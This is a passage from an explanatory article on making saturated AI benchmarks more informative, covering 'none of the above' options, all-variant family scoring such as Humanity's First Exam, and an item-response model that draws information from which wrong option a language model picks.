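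A model that can tell when to reply "none" is useful, so there is a good case that this version is valid. The rates depend heavily on the format, though. When the researchers asked the questions separately and listed "none" among the options, Flash-Lite answered 24% of the impossible questions instead of 70%, and Qwen3-32B answered 52% instead of 99%. Most models also rejected more correct answers in this format. Some of the difference between models therefore comes from how readily they reply "none", much as models differ in how readily they call a statement true on a select-all-that-apply test.

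*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* mentions a method by Salido and colleagues (2025) that replaces the correct option with "none of the others". A test that uses this method also needs unaltered questions, because otherwise a model can get full marks by always choosing that option.

### Every variant or no credit

Testers can also make a benchmark harder by scoring related questions together. One method gives credit for a four-option question only if the model answers it correctly in all four rotations of its options, which lowers the chance of earning credit by random guessing from 1 in 4 to 1 in 256.

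In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied this kind of scoring to very easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The other three prompts in a family change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). A model gets credit for a family only if it solves all four variants across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

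The exam doesn't reuse old questions, and models write their answers instead of choosing from a list. But it shows how strict scoring, which credits a family only if the model solves it every time, affects results when each question has one right answer. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and each solved every family at least once when given several attempts. Under strict scoring, they ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families solved at least once and the share solved every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

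The $p^k$ formula predicts much of the wider spread at the top. If errors were independent, models with 96% and 98% accuracy on each variant would get all four variants right 85% and 92% of the time, turning a two-point gap into a seven-point one. If they also had to succeed on four attempts at each variant, they would need 16 independent successes, and their scores would fall to 52% and 72%. Scores above 80% would then mean that mistakes recur on the same prompts.

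The strict score separates the first and fifth models by 11.9 points, or about 2.9 standard errors with 136 families. On single attempts, a gap of two points over 544 prompts would be about 1.9 standard errors. The strict score might therefore separate the models better, but because of rounding, the single-attempt gap could be anywhere from one point to three, and three points would also be about 2.9 standard errors.

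The pooling study allows a cleaner comparison because it also reports how often models got all five questions in a QuALITY group right in the original format. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 78.7% of groups and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 64.3%. Counting groups instead of questions widens the gap between them from 3.9 points to 14.4 without changing the questions. But there are only 300 groups, so the standard error is also larger, and the gap falls from 4.4 standard errors to 4.0.

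The best argument for scoring whole families of questions is that it measures consistency, which matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised. A model may count mugs correctly in one picture and fail in a slightly different one, and its average score doesn't show how often this happens. Ordinary benchmarks could also measure consistency if their makers wrote variants of each question, but they would have to check the answer to every variant.

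The scores don't measure how often models fail easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had failed it at least once in four attempts. The exam is also largely a test of vision. According to Rojas, 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, and mistakes in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers. More reasoning helped much less with those mistakes than with text problems.

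### Learning from the wrong answers

Researchers can also look more closely at the answers they already have instead of making the test harder. Ordinary scoring treats all wrong options alike, although some mistakes suggest more knowledge than others. In one ARC question, the correct answer is the Sun, and models with some relevant knowledge tend to choose Saturn when they get it wrong.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, built a statistical model of these choices in August 2026. They started from the nominal response model, a 1972 extension of item response theory that gives each option its own curve. A language model of ability $\theta$ chooses option $k$ with probability

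$$P_k = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + c_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\theta + c_j}},$$

where $c_k$ is the option's general appeal and $a_k$ sets how that appeal changes with ability. They then added terms for how sharply a language model's probabilities favour one option, which answer positions it prefers, and how it guesses when a question is too hard.

In the 1972 version, the information in one answer splits into two parts. With $P$ for the chance of a correct answer and $Q = 1-P$, it works out as

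$$I = PQ\,(a_{\text{correct}} - \bar{a}_{\text{wrong}})^2 + Q\,\text{Var}(a_{\text{wrong}}),$$

where the mean and variance are taken over the wrong options, weighted by how often the model picks each. The left-hand term is the information from knowing whether the answer is right. The right-hand term is the extra information from knowing which wrong option the model chose, and it is zero only if all the wrong options respond to ability in the same way.

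Fei and colleagues fitted their statistical model to the answers of 189 language models to 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. Taking into account which wrong option a model chose increased the information from a question by 101% on average, which is like doubling the length of the test. When they used only the questions a model got wrong, they ranked the models in nearly the same order as with all the data (a correlation of 0.94). A ranking based only on whether each answer was right came closer, with a correlation of 0.98.

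They also compared their ability estimates with ratings from Arena.ai, a site where people choose between two models' replies to open-ended prompts. Across 48 models, the estimates had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings, compared with 0.87 for ordinary accuracy. The other remedies here come with no similar evidence that rescoring the same answers brings a ranking closer to an outside measure. People's preferences also reflect style, so the ratings are an imperfect measure of ability.

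The gain is smaller where saturation is worst. Both terms in the formula contain $Q$, so both are small for a model that makes hardly any mistakes. The relative gain also shrinks as $P$ rises. If a model's wrong answers are spread over the options in the same way at both accuracy levels, the percentage gain at 95% accuracy is about half of what it is at 50%. The 101% gain is an average over all levels of ability, and the 189 models range from tiny ones released in 2019 to some of the strongest open-weight models of 2026.

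The same caution applies to the paper's finding that 41 well-chosen questions can stand in for all 31,554. The model rankings from the two sets have a correlation of 0.85 on a scale that compares every pair of models, so about one pair in 13 comes out in a different order. In a group this varied, most of those pairs are probably models of similar ability, which a saturated test already fails to separate.

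The researchers collected the probability each model assigned to each option, without letting the models reason first. These probabilities are often unavailable for closed models and reasoning models. Testers could still record which wrong option such a model chose, but the best score on GPQA Diamond leaves only about seven wrong answers to analyse.
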